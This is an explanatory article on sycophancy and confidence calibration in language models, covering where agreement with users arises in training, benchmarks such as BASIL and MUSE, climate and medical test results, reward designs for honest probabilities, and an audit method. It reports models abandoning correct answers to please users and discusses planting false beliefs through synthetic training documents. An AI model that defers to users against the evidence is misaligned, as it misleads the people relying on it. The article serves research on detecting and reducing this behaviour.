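This is weak evidence that sycophantic training is harmless. The training was short, and at first the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The main results don't include how often it agreed with users afterwards, so it may not have become much more sycophantic. The test also measured token probabilities on questions where no user gave an opinion. A model could learn to agree with people, and to sound certain while doing so, without those probabilities changing.

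### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy seems to combine at least two behaviours with different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt and ranked sources in the same order as its later versions. The tendency to drop an answer after the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every checkpoint with assistant training.

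An advocate's page included in a prompt could sway a model through a tendency it learned in pretraining. An advocate who argues with the assistant would also exploit its tendency to agree with users, which developed later, during assistant training.

Researchers disagree about which later training stage most increases agreement with users. As noted earlier, agreement more than doubled during preference training in the smaller Olmo 3 model. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes only 2.2 percentage points of Olmo 3's increase to that stage, compared with 8.0 for supervised fine-tuning and 11.7 for the final round of reinforcement learning. The answer probably depends on the kind of agreement measured. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also reports a test in which even base models often gave up correct answers, and did so less often after supervised fine-tuning.

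A fixed rule does the judging in the final round, so people's preference for agreement can't directly explain an increase there. Reward models may still contribute in systems that use them. Fein and colleagues found that when a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred agreement 24–63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right.

### When moving towards the user is right

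A model that abandons the right answer to a settled question has made a mistake, but on an open question some movement toward a user's view may be correct, because the user's opinion can be evidence. For example, the model that has read all twenty studies of the preservative gives harm a probability of 84%. If people who believe the preservative is harmful are 1.2 times as common when it is harmful as when it is not, one such opinion should raise the probability to 86%. A user's description of a new positive study should instead raise it from 84% to 88%. A model that jumps to 95% after only the opinion has given that opinion more weight than three such studies.

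Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, proposed a way to separate these cases without knowing the truth. They ask a model for a probability under three conditions. In one, the prompt contains only the evidence. In another, it adds that a named third party believes the claim, and in the last, the user says "I believe" it. The third party's opinion stands in for what an opinion is worth as evidence. Any further movement when the user holds the same opinion counts as sycophancy:

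$$\text{user effect} = \log\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{third}}}{1-p_{\text{third}}}.$$

The researchers used three tasks without clear-cut answers: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average change in log-odds.

| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's |
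|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

A user effect of 0.62 would move a probability from 50% to 65%, while an effect of 0.07 would move it to 52%. Most of GPT-4o mini's total movement came from the presence of an opinion in the prompt, regardless of who held it, so a test without the third party would have greatly overstated its sycophancy. The figures also depend on the method. The smallest model's user effect fell to 0.35 when the researchers asked each question five times.

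The third-party condition is an imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one person's view may suggest that the user shares it, which would make the comparison understate sycophancy. The comparison can also overstate it, because a user who is a toxicologist deserves more weight than a stranger with a random first name.

BASIL also checks whether sycophancy makes a model's reasoning less coherent. The researchers ask the model for its starting probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. They apply Bayes' rule to these numbers and compare the result with the probability the model states. Pressure from a user who believed the claim usually increased the error if the model had already moved too far towards the claim, but reduced it if the model had moved too little. The reduction doesn't mean the model weighed the evidence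 better, because a push towards the claim will almost always reduce the error of a model that moved too little.

A model may also yield because it was unsure of its answer to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, developed a test called MUSE to separate this from deference. They ask a model the same question up to 100 times and record the share of samples $p_a$ that give each answer $a$. The spread of answers is the entropy

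$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

which is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the model splits evenly between two. In a separate conversation, the model answers a shorter version of the question and the user suggests a different, wrong option. The researchers call it "pure sycophancy" if the model switches despite an entropy of zero. The table shows how often models switched.

| Subject | Seven-model average, $H = 0$ | Seven-model average, $H > 0$ | GPT-5.4, $H = 0$ | GPT-5.4, $H > 0$ |
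|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29% | 40% | 17% | 18% |
| Medical treatment | 25% | 35% | 10% | 16% |
| Economics | 10% | 38% | 6% | 22% |
| Business | 16% | 30% | 14% | 30% |

Models gave way to users more often when their answers had varied, but still did so fairly often when their answers had not. Guo and colleagues found that models yielded more in both cases when the user seemed more expert or the suggestion was more plausible. For some models, whether their answers had varied made little difference. Olmo 3.1 32B, for example, switched on about 5% of business questions in either case.

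A model can give the same answer every time and still be uncertain. If it assigns harm a probability of 84% and always chooses the likelier option, it will say "yes" in all 100 samples. MUSE would record an entropy of zero and attribute any later change in the answer entirely to sycophancy, even though uncertainty was justified. On contested science, it would be better to measure the model's probability directly and check how far it moved.

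BASIL corrects for the value of an opinion as evidence, while MUSE corrects for the model's doubt about its own answer. Both corrections matter on open questions, where a well-calibrated model should often be unsure. If the pattern in MUSE holds for such questions, an advocate will sway the assistant most easily on them.

### Scientific claims under pressure

Koneru and colleagues tested how far a user can move a model's judgment of evidence that experts had graded in climate assessments. They asked for the experts' confidence level neutrally, and also had the user state a wrong level, challenge the right one, or claim that several researchers disagreed with it. The wrong level was always at the far end of the scale, so a model that always agreed with the user would score zero.

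Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were right about half the time when they were given only the claim and asked neutrally. Their accuracy fell below 8% when the user cited other researchers. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 3.5 percentage points when the user cited other researchers, but about 17 when the user simply challenged the rating. The next table shows how accuracy changed as the prompt included more of the assessment, with the user citing other researchers each time.

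| Model | Claim only | Plus the evidence | Plus the research gaps | Plus the experts' explanation of their confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Describing the evidence helped two of these models resist but made the other two yield more, and listing the research gaps made those two yield further. Koneru and colleagues suggest that caveats on their own may give a model room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. If so, an honest account of what scientists don't know could make an assistant more likely to give in to users, unless it also explains how much those gaps matter. The recovery in the last column is only weak evidence that this explanation helps, since it usually reveals the answer.

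These results probably overstate sycophancy. The published prompts end with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that complied may have been following an instruction. A report that several researchers doubt a claim is also some evidence against it, though not enough to justify moving from "very high" to "low". The test had no third-party condition like BASIL's to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence. Also, 76% of the claims were labelled "high" or "very high", so users mostly pushed towards doubt, whereas an alarmist who overstates the evidence pushes towards more confidence.

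Models responded very differently when sceptical users asked for explanations. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) reported on 135,000 answers from versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. None of the models shifted to false balance.

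When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama's rate of phrases asserting the scientific consensus on climate nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185 on the study's scale. A separate judge found Llama's answer to the sceptic more assertive than its answer to a neutral user in 63.6% of pairs. Qwen asserted the consensus moderately more, in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed. A merely concerned user had almost no effect on any of the three models.

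Llama's rebuttals became slightly weaker when a sceptical user repeated vaccine myths, although its rebuttals of climate myths had become stronger. As a user pressed it harder about climate over five turns, Llama stated the basic facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly.

Cheon also tested whether a simple classifier could detect the user's scepticism in the models' internal activations. It always could in Llama and Qwen, but it was right only 72% of the time in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seems robust because it largely fails to register the scepticism. The climate-assessment results make this kind of interpretation risky, since a Mistral model of the same size changed its ratings drastically when a user disagreed.

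 Picking a label on request and explaining the science in free text may simply test different behaviours.

All of these questions concerned settled science, where a firm answer is right. A sceptical user adds no evidence for the consensus, so Llama's extra assertiveness was a reaction to the user's doubt rather than to new information. That does little harm when the question is whether people are warming the climate. If the model reacted in the same way to someone who doubted the claim that the brain contains a spoonful of plastic, it would state a disputed figure more firmly because a user had questioned it.

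### When the training text and the user share a side

None of the studies described here tested how a model trained on alarmist pages about the preservative responds when a campaigner asks it for advice, so the combined effect is a matter of conjecture.

The training text and the user's opinion might act independently. If each doubled the odds the model gives to harm, the probability would rise from 84% to 95%. They might also reinforce each other. A campaigner's question resembles the pages in the training text, so it could prompt the model to answer as a campaigner would. Preference training could then favour an answer that both agrees with the user and sounds confident.

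The combined effect may also be smaller, because a model that is already nearly certain has little room to become more so, and the MUSE results suggest that models yield less when their answers are consistent. The same consistency could make the model resist a user who doubts the harm. One-sided training would then make it agree readily with campaigners and argue with sceptics, even when the sceptics have better evidence.

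Researchers could test this by extending the microplastics experiment proposed earlier. They would take the copies trained on even pages (A) and alarmist pages (B) and give each copy an alarmist opinion from either a third party or the user. With $L$ again standing for the log-odds of harm, the interaction is

$$(L_{B,\text{user}} - L_{B,\text{third}}) - (L_{A,\text{user}} - L_{A,\text{third}}).$$

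A positive value would mean that alarmist training made the model more deferential to an alarmist user, and a value near zero would mean that the effects of the training and the user's stance simply add together. Repeating the test with a dismissive user would show whether the model became more deferential to everyone or only to users who share the stance of its training text. Running the test before and after preference training would show whether preference training strengthens the effect.

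## Training a model to match its confidence to the evidence

To match an assistant's confidence to the evidence, developers can change its training text, the reward that shapes its answers, or the written rules that define a good answer. The best-tested methods change the reward, but most of them need questions with known answers, which contested science doesn't have.

### Changing the training text

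One proposal is to rewrite an advocate's claims so that each qualification is in the same sentence as the claim. For example, "This preservative causes tumours", with a caution at the foot of the page, would become "Very large doses of this preservative caused tumours in rats". Labels at the top or bottom of a page have little effect, but a model trained on the rewritten sentence can't learn to predict the finding without its limits.

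The evidence for this is indirect. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, added words such as "likely" to models' own answers to trivia questions and trained the models on the result. The models learned to hedge more accurately when the hedge was part of the answer than when it followed in a separate sentence. The researchers suggest that hedges are easier to learn in the flow of a sentence. However, they rewrote short answers, and the result might not hold for source documents.

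A rewriter also needs the information that the campaign page leaves out. A language model that sees only the page can replace "proves" with "suggests", but it can't add the missing information about smokers. If it softens every sentence regardless of the evidence, a model trained on its text will learn to hedge everything. "Smoking may cause lung cancer" misleads readers too, and someone who finds "may" in every answer can't tell a well-tested claim from a guess. A developer could guard against this by testing the rewriter on settled claims and rejecting it if it hedges them.

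Another proposal is to pair each one-sided page with counterarguments, ideally in the same document, so that the model learns to predict both. In the closest test, by Churina and colleagues, models still gave many false answers when half the new text was true, so counterarguments may reduce the effect of one-sided text without eliminating it.

Pairing can also create false balance, for example if a page on smoking and lung cancer is paired with a tobacco company's reply. It would be better to pair the preservative campaign page with the evidence it omitted, namely the eight null studies and the total number of studies.

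Developers could instead remove advocacy text or down-weight it by multiplying its contribution to the training loss by a number below one. Partial removal may achieve little. Slocum and colleagues typically planted a claim with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so a filter that caught three-quarters of their largest set of 40,000 would still have left 10,000, which is enough. A filter might do better on ordinary web text, because their documents were unusually concentrated.

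Removing the campaign page entirely could leave the model too confident that the preservative is safe, because it might never learn of the twelve real studies the page reports. A filter would also have to recognise advocacy, which it can't do just by counting hedges and boosters.

### Changing what a page teaches

Penman changed what the model learned from the documents without changing the documents themselves. During training, each page produces a gradient, which is the set of small parameter changes that would make the page easier to predict. Penman's module, called Goggles, takes the gradient and the model's internal activity as input and adds a correction before the parameters change. The finished model runs without the module.

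To build the module, Penman generated about 40,000 documents on roughly 4,000 invented subjects, with about ten questions on each, and added four larger existing sets of false documents. Penman told a copy of the model that the documents were fictional and had it answer the questions. Penman then adjusted the module until a model that trained through it, without seeing any label, gave similar answers. Penman also checked whether the model still answered unrelated questions as it had before.

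Penman built one module to teach the model that documents were fiction, and another to teach it that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted them as a test. The table shows how often the trained model treated the content as false on subjects new to both modules.

| What the documents described | Fiction module | Planted-test module |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran winning the Olympic 100 metres | 94% | 99% |
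| An invented dentist | 76% | 90% |
| 24 invented novelists | 89% | 93% |
| 50 other invented people and things | 94% | 98% |

Penman's headline figure of about 91% matches the average of both columns. The fiction module alone averages 88%, still far above the 9% with labels. The effect lasted through 656 training steps, and the model's knowledge of related true facts hardly changed. Using the instructed copy to supervise the training directly worked at least as well on the first two subjects, but that method needs new questions and answers for every subject.

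Teaching a model that a page is "one side's case" would be harder than teaching it that a page is fiction. With fiction, the model can treat every invented claim the same way, and even the planted-test module taught that the claims were fabricated. But with an advocate's page, the model should accept that rats grew tumours, doubt the conclusion about food, and allow for studies that the page doesn't mention.

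The method could probably be adapted, since the module learns to reproduce whatever answers the instructed copy gives. Researchers could invent thousands of substances, write twenty study results for each, and put only the favourable ones in the training pages. They would give the instructed copy all twenty. The module would then learn to lower the model's confidence from 99% towards 84%.

On a real page, however, the module could not count the missing studies. It could learn a typical discount for one-sided writing, but that discount would be too large for some pages and too small for others.

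Penman tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and trained only a small add-on to it. Each module took about 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips. The modules stopped working if later training used smaller steps than were used to build them, which could be a problem in pretraining.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess scores as well as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the squared error that the Brier score uses:

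$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The first term grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right, and the second is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 when the model reports 60% confidence and 0.20 when it reports 100%.

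Both parts of the reward are necessary. If developers rewarded only the squared error, the 60% answer would score −0.24 on average, and the model could do better by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence, which scores zero, the maximum. The logarithmic score has a similar problem even when a right answer also earns a point, because the 60% answer would score about −0.07 on average, still less than the zero for an obviously wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works for the Brier score and other suitably bounded rules.

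The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 20,000 questions. Each question required facts from several paragraphs, and some of those paragraphs had been removed. Ordinary training produced 63.0% right answers and a calibration error of 0.37. That error equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed complete certainty every time. Training with the new reward cut the error to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy, 62.1%. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34.

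The benefit was smaller on six other sets of questions, where the average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. The model's confidences in contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* identifies one reason why such rewards fall short. Before this training, three open models reported a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of those answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model actually tries. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states confidence level $i$, the training pressure on that level is

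$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that level and $J$ is the average over all levels. A level that the model almost never states gets almost no pressure, however well it would score. A model that had learned to sound sure from assertive text might be hard to correct for the same reason, although the researchers didn't test this.

CalibSFT, the proposed remedy, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the overall success rate and that answer's own result (1 or 0). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average across all 50 is still 40%. The training set includes equal numbers of answers at each target, so the model trains on the whole range. It learns to give its wrong answers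 low confidence, but it doesn't learn the reasoning that led to them.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports experiments on Qwen3-8B with five kinds of reinforcement learning, and calibration improved with all five. With Damani and colleagues' reward, the calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. The error also fell when the model expressed its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high". CalibSFT alone was not enough, because on general questions it made the model worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

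### Matching the wording to the model's own doubt

Faithful uncertainty tuning, the method Eikema and colleagues used, doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from the model and, for a given answer, measured how often the others were compatible with it. They then converted this rate into words, such as "likely" for 60% and "certain" for 95%, based on research on how people understand these words. A second model rewrote the answer to include this wording, and they trained the original model on the results.

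Researchers scored how well a model's wording matched the consistency of its answers, from 0.5 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when a prompt asked it to express uncertainty. Training raised the score to 0.73 with hedges added at the end of an answer and to 0.78 with hedges worked into the answer. The share of correct answers fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

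This could correct a model that had picked up campaigners' bold style but was still internally uncertain. It wouldn't help if one-sided text had changed the model's underlying probabilities. If the model calls the preservative harmful in all ten answers, the method trains it to describe the harm as certain. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still be confidently wrong.

Faithful hedging isn't always helpful. In about a third of its answers, the trained model described its own claims as "impossible". In one sentence, it named a film's director and called it "unlikely" that this person had directed the film. "I don't know" would have been a clearer way to tell the user the same thing.

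Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, changed models' stated confidence without retraining them. In three small models, they found one internal signal of whether an answer was likely to be right and another, almost unrelated, that controlled stated confidence. Adjusting the second signal to match the first made calibration four to seven times better. There is good reason to ask for the answer and the confidence separately, because asking for both in one reply made the two signals oppose each other. The method still depends on known answers, which the researchers used to find the first signal.

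### Training without an answer key

For open questions, developers could score a model against expert grades instead of known answers. They could show it a climate claim, ask how likely experts are to have assigned each confidence level, and reward a low ranked probability score, which penalises near misses less than distant ones. For free text, they could reward the model for using GRADE's phrases, such as "may improve" where a panel found low certainty.

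The model might learn how panels write instead of how they judge evidence, since even a simple keyword program could guess many of the IPCC's labels. To reduce this risk, developers could rewrite every claim in the same neutral style without changing its content, use equal numbers of claims with each label, and test the model on subjects left out of training. These steps would not prevent the model from learning the panels' errors.

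Completed experiments offer a better substitute. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) assembled 96,000 training examples from three fields of biology: drug effects in cancer cells, gene-disabling experiments and studies of genetic associations. In each example, they hid the result of one experiment and showed the model up to 16 related results. The model had to give the probability that the hidden result would support a stated hypothesis. Because the researchers knew the hidden result, they could grade the forecast with an ordinary scoring rule.

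The commercial models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could rank the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores were no better than that of a constant 50% prediction. The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B in three ways. Two versions wrote a probability, one after reasoning and one without, and were rewarded based on the Brier score. The third, a classifier, output a number directly and was trained with the logarithmic score. The classifier had the best Brier score, 0.177, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50% prediction.

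The study also measured how far each new result moved the model's belief. The size of an update is

$$w = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}.$$

Igoe and colleagues compared these updates with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large. Untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The version trained to state a probability immediately had a slope of 0.89, but the classifier's was only 0.41. A model that overreacts to each result would be especially easy to mislead with a page of twelve positive results, and some of this training would probably make it harder to mislead.

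Training on a scoring rule did not by itself make updating consistent. The researchers gave each model a supporting result, an equal and opposite result, and then both together. The effect of the pair should equal the two separate effects combined. The table shows the factor by which the model's odds typically differed from this standard, where 1 is an exact match.

| Model | Factor |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3, no reasoning | 5.7 |
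| Trained classifier | 2.6 |
| Trained to state a probability immediately | 1.24 |
| Trained to reason first | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.06 |

Of the three trained versions, the classifier made the best forecasts but combined evidence much less consistently than the other two. It also gave more weight to whichever result came first. A scoring rule is applied to each probability separately, so a model can score well even if its answers to related questions are inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had none of the special training, did best on this test.

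The skill transferred only partly between fields. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of its improvement. Its probabilities were still sensible, but it was worse at identifying which hypotheses were more likely. Half the hypotheses in every field were true by design, which may explain why the probabilities transferred so well.

This approach suits the problem of advocacy because developers could vary how they present the evidence while keeping the hidden result the same. They could write up the same findings neutrally in one example and as a campaign page in another. A model that became more confident because of the tone would lose points. They could also leave out unfavourable results in other examples, so that the model would have to learn how much to discount a one-sided selection. Igoe and colleagues used plain summaries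 of results, but they suggest studying how models respond to missing detail and conflicts of interest.

A model can learn to predict the next result without learning the truth. If every study of the preservative fails to control for smoking, the next one will probably find harm too, and the model would score well for predicting that even if the preservative were harmless. The hidden results would therefore need to include some from stronger kinds of study than the ones the model sees.

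Developers could also reward consistency directly. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models on groups of related questions and penalizing answers that don't fit together. For example, a model could read an even-handed account and an alarmist account of the same twenty studies on a preservative, and be penalized if its answers differed. Developers could apply this penalty without knowing whether the preservative is harmful.

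Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that always gives 95% confidence is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend adding an ordinary training objective, and they cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. Combining consistency with forecasts of hidden results seems the most promising option, because the forecasts would tie the model's confidence to evidence.

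### What the companies' written rules ask for

Developers also need to decide what counts as a good answer to a contested question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats calibration as part of honesty. It says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should follow evidence and sound reasoning even when they conflict with the position of an official scientific body. On contested topics, it calls for balanced information and neutral terms, but it rejects false balance and says Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

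OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce harm from a model's mistakes. When OpenAI announced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it also asked models to avoid steering users with an agenda.

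*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the priority of each rule in that earlier version. Taking an objective point of view and avoiding sycophancy were user-level rules, while expressing uncertainty was only a guideline. OpenAI explains that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so a campaign group could build an assistant that argues the group's case with few hedges. The rules also allow the assistant to present a view from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, so a user could ask for a one-sided essay about the preservative and get one.

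The two documents would probably lead to similar answers to a neutral question about the preservative, but they differ more in their reasons. Anthropic treats both too much and too little hedging as failures of honesty. OpenAI's passage on harm gives a reason to hedge but none to limit hedging. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, addressed this by ranking a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. That ranking doesn't help much with an open question, because nobody yet knows which answer is right.

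Anthropic's rule also limits how far developers should rely on expert grades. A model that always repeated IARC's labels would break the rule whenever the evidence supported a different conclusion. But letting a model contradict expert bodies is risky if one-sided text has distorted how it weighs evidence, because it may treat a campaigner's selective account of the evidence as the better argument.

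Written rules matter only if training makes a model follow them. In the ConflictScore experiment, telling models to hedge and consider all sides barely changed their reports on contentious questions. Penman notes that developers increasingly train models on synthetic documents to shape the models' values, and cites Anthropic's constitution as an example. Such documents could include many worked examples of answers to partly settled questions.

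### A good answer about processed meat

Processed meat would make a useful example because its evidence is firm in some places and weak in others. A user who asks whether bacon causes cancer could get this answer:

"Processed meat probably raises the risk of bowel cancer slightly. People who eat 50 grams a day have about an 18% higher risk than people who eat none. Other habits could explain part of the difference, but if the meat causes all of it, about 47 in 1,000 people who eat that much would get bowel cancer in their lifetime, instead of 40. The danger is far smaller than that of smoking, even though the World Health Organization's cancer agency puts both in its top category. Whether to eat less also depends on how much you enjoy it."

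The answer states the association, the agency's category and the comparison with smoking without hedging, but treats how much of the difference the meat causes as uncertain. It uses "probably" for the causal claim and "if" for the calculation that depends on that claim. The advice is separate because people who agree on the risk can still choose differently.

An answer that hedged everything might read "Some studies suggest that processed meat may possibly be linked to certain health outcomes". This is true, but a reader would not learn which cancer is involved or that the risk is small. An answer with false balance might read "Some scientists believe bacon causes cancer, while others say it is safe". That would misrepresent the NutriRECS panel, which did not find that processed meat was safe.

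Expert grades can train this kind of answer only if developers split the question as the experts did. IARC graded the evidence that processed meat can cause cancer, while NutriRECS graded the evidence that eating less of it helps. A reward that combined both grades into a single label for "bacon causes cancer" would train the model to express moderate confidence in both claims. Separate rewards could train it to express high confidence that the hazard exists and lower confidence that eating less would help a particular person.

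## Auditing a model for one-sided confidence

A developer can audit a model by comparing its confidence before and after a change in training. The audit can use training the developer has already done, whereas the missing experiment on tone would require specially written text. No published study appears to have run such an audit from start to finish, though researchers have tested most of its parts.

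### The steps of an audit

1. The auditor collects claims that a scientific body has graded for strength of evidence, with similar numbers at each grade. About half should be alarming and half reassuring.
2. The auditor asks about each claim in neutral wording and in a mirrored pair of wordings, one leaning towards each side, and repeats every question several times.
3. In one set of conversations, the model gives a number or picks a grade. In a separate set, it explains the claim freely, and the auditor scores the wording.
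4. The auditor puts the same questions to the model before the training, the model after it, and a control copy that had the same amount of training on neutral text about the same subject.
5. The auditor compares the changes, keeping alarming and reassuring claims apart.

The last step matters because opposite changes can cancel out. If a model's confidence scores rise by 0.8 of a grade on alarming claims and fall by 0.8 on reassuring ones, the overall average stays the same although the model has become very one-sided. If both rise, the model has become more confident about both kinds of claims.

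The auditor should first rewrite the claims in one neutral style, as in training on expert grades. Adding a few meaningless claims is a useful check. Lacombe and colleagues gave models satirical news and nonsensical sentences along with the climate claims, and the models fairly often answered "I don't know", which suggests they weren't labelling the climate claims at random.

### Mirrored questions and repeated ones

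Given the same evidence, a model should reach the same conclusion whether a user asks if a treatment works or if it doesn't. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models, using trial abstracts from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. The models' answers to positive and negative versions of the same question agreed 72.0% of the time.

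More than a quarter of the conclusions differed between framings, but most of that disagreement was ordinary randomness. When the researchers asked the positive version twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time, so framing accounted for about 4 percentage points. That gap grew to almost 8 points in conversations where the user kept pressing one side. An audit can't separate the effect of framing from randomness unless it repeats questions.

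When the answers are probabilities, mirrored questions also reveal a model's tendency to agree with whatever claim the question contains. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that the preservative causes cancer and, in another conversation, a 60% chance that it doesn't. The second answer implies a 40% chance that it does. The two estimates average 60%, and the tendency to agree explains the 20-point gap between each estimate and that average.

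This correction doesn't work for grades of evidence, because the evidence can be weak both for the claim that the preservative causes cancer and for the claim that it doesn't. An auditor who asks for grades should keep the claim fixed and change only the lead-in, for example from "I'm worried about this preservative" to "I'm tired of scare stories about this preservative".

The format of the question has to stay the same in both rounds of the audit. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on everyday moral dilemmas and found that trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts. Verdicts changed about as often (4–13%) when the same question was repeated without edits. Retelling the dilemma from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changes to the instructions, such as asking for the explanation before the verdict, had the largest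 effect, and verdicts from different structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. Judging moral dilemmas is a different task from grading evidence, but an auditor who changed the format between rounds could easily mistake an effect this large for an effect of training.

### Four claims before and after training

Suppose experts have graded four alarming claims about the preservative as 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) and 3 (very high). A model's score can fall between these grades. For example, if it gives 60% probability to "low", 30% to "medium" and 10% to "high", its score is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$. The scores in this table are invented.

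| Experts' grade | Before training | After one-sided text | Control, after neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Average overconfidence | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Slope | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With $s_i$ for the model's score on claim $i$, $g_i$ for the experts' grade and $\bar g$ for the average grade, the last two rows are

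$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - g_i), \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)\,s_i}{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}.$$

The slope measures how much the model's score rises from one grade to the next, and a slope of 1 would match the experts. After the one-sided text, the score for the weakest claim rose by 1.5 and the score for the strongest by only 0.1, so the model now rates all four claims as fairly well supported. Some of this would have happened with neutral text. Subtracting the control's results leaves a rise of 0.7 in overconfidence and a fall of 0.40 in the slope.

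An audit needs both the average overconfidence and the slope. A model that scored every claim 1.5 would have an average overconfidence of zero, but its slope would also be zero because it would not separate strong evidence from weak. A model with scores of 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.0 would be overconfident by 0.45 on average but would still separate them, with a slope of 0.70. A developer could largely correct the second model by lowering all its scores by the same amount, but doing this to the first model would leave its slope at zero.

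Real models show the same split. In the climate test by Lacombe and colleagues, Mixtral 8x22B had the steepest slope (0.360) but was also among the most overconfident, with ratings averaging 0.418 of a grade too high. Gemma 7B was less overconfident (0.305), but its slope was only 0.049, so its ratings barely distinguished strong evidence from weak. An auditor who looked only at average overconfidence would have picked Gemma, the worse model. The invented example is generous compared with these slopes.

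The slope can also mislead because the scale stops at 3. A model that becomes more confident about everything has little room to rise on the strongest claims, and this alone lowers its slope. Comparing log-odds as well as grades would help detect this effect.

Four claims are far too few for a real audit. The scores in the example rose by 0.775 on average after the one-sided text, but the rises varied so much that a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about −0.2 to 1.7. With 100 claims and the same average and variation, the interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.9.

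### Scoring the wording

The simplest measure of wording counts boosters, subtracts hedges and divides by length. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used one, with "clearly" and "definitely" among the boosters and "seems" and "perhaps" among the hedges:

$$\text{net assertiveness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}}$$

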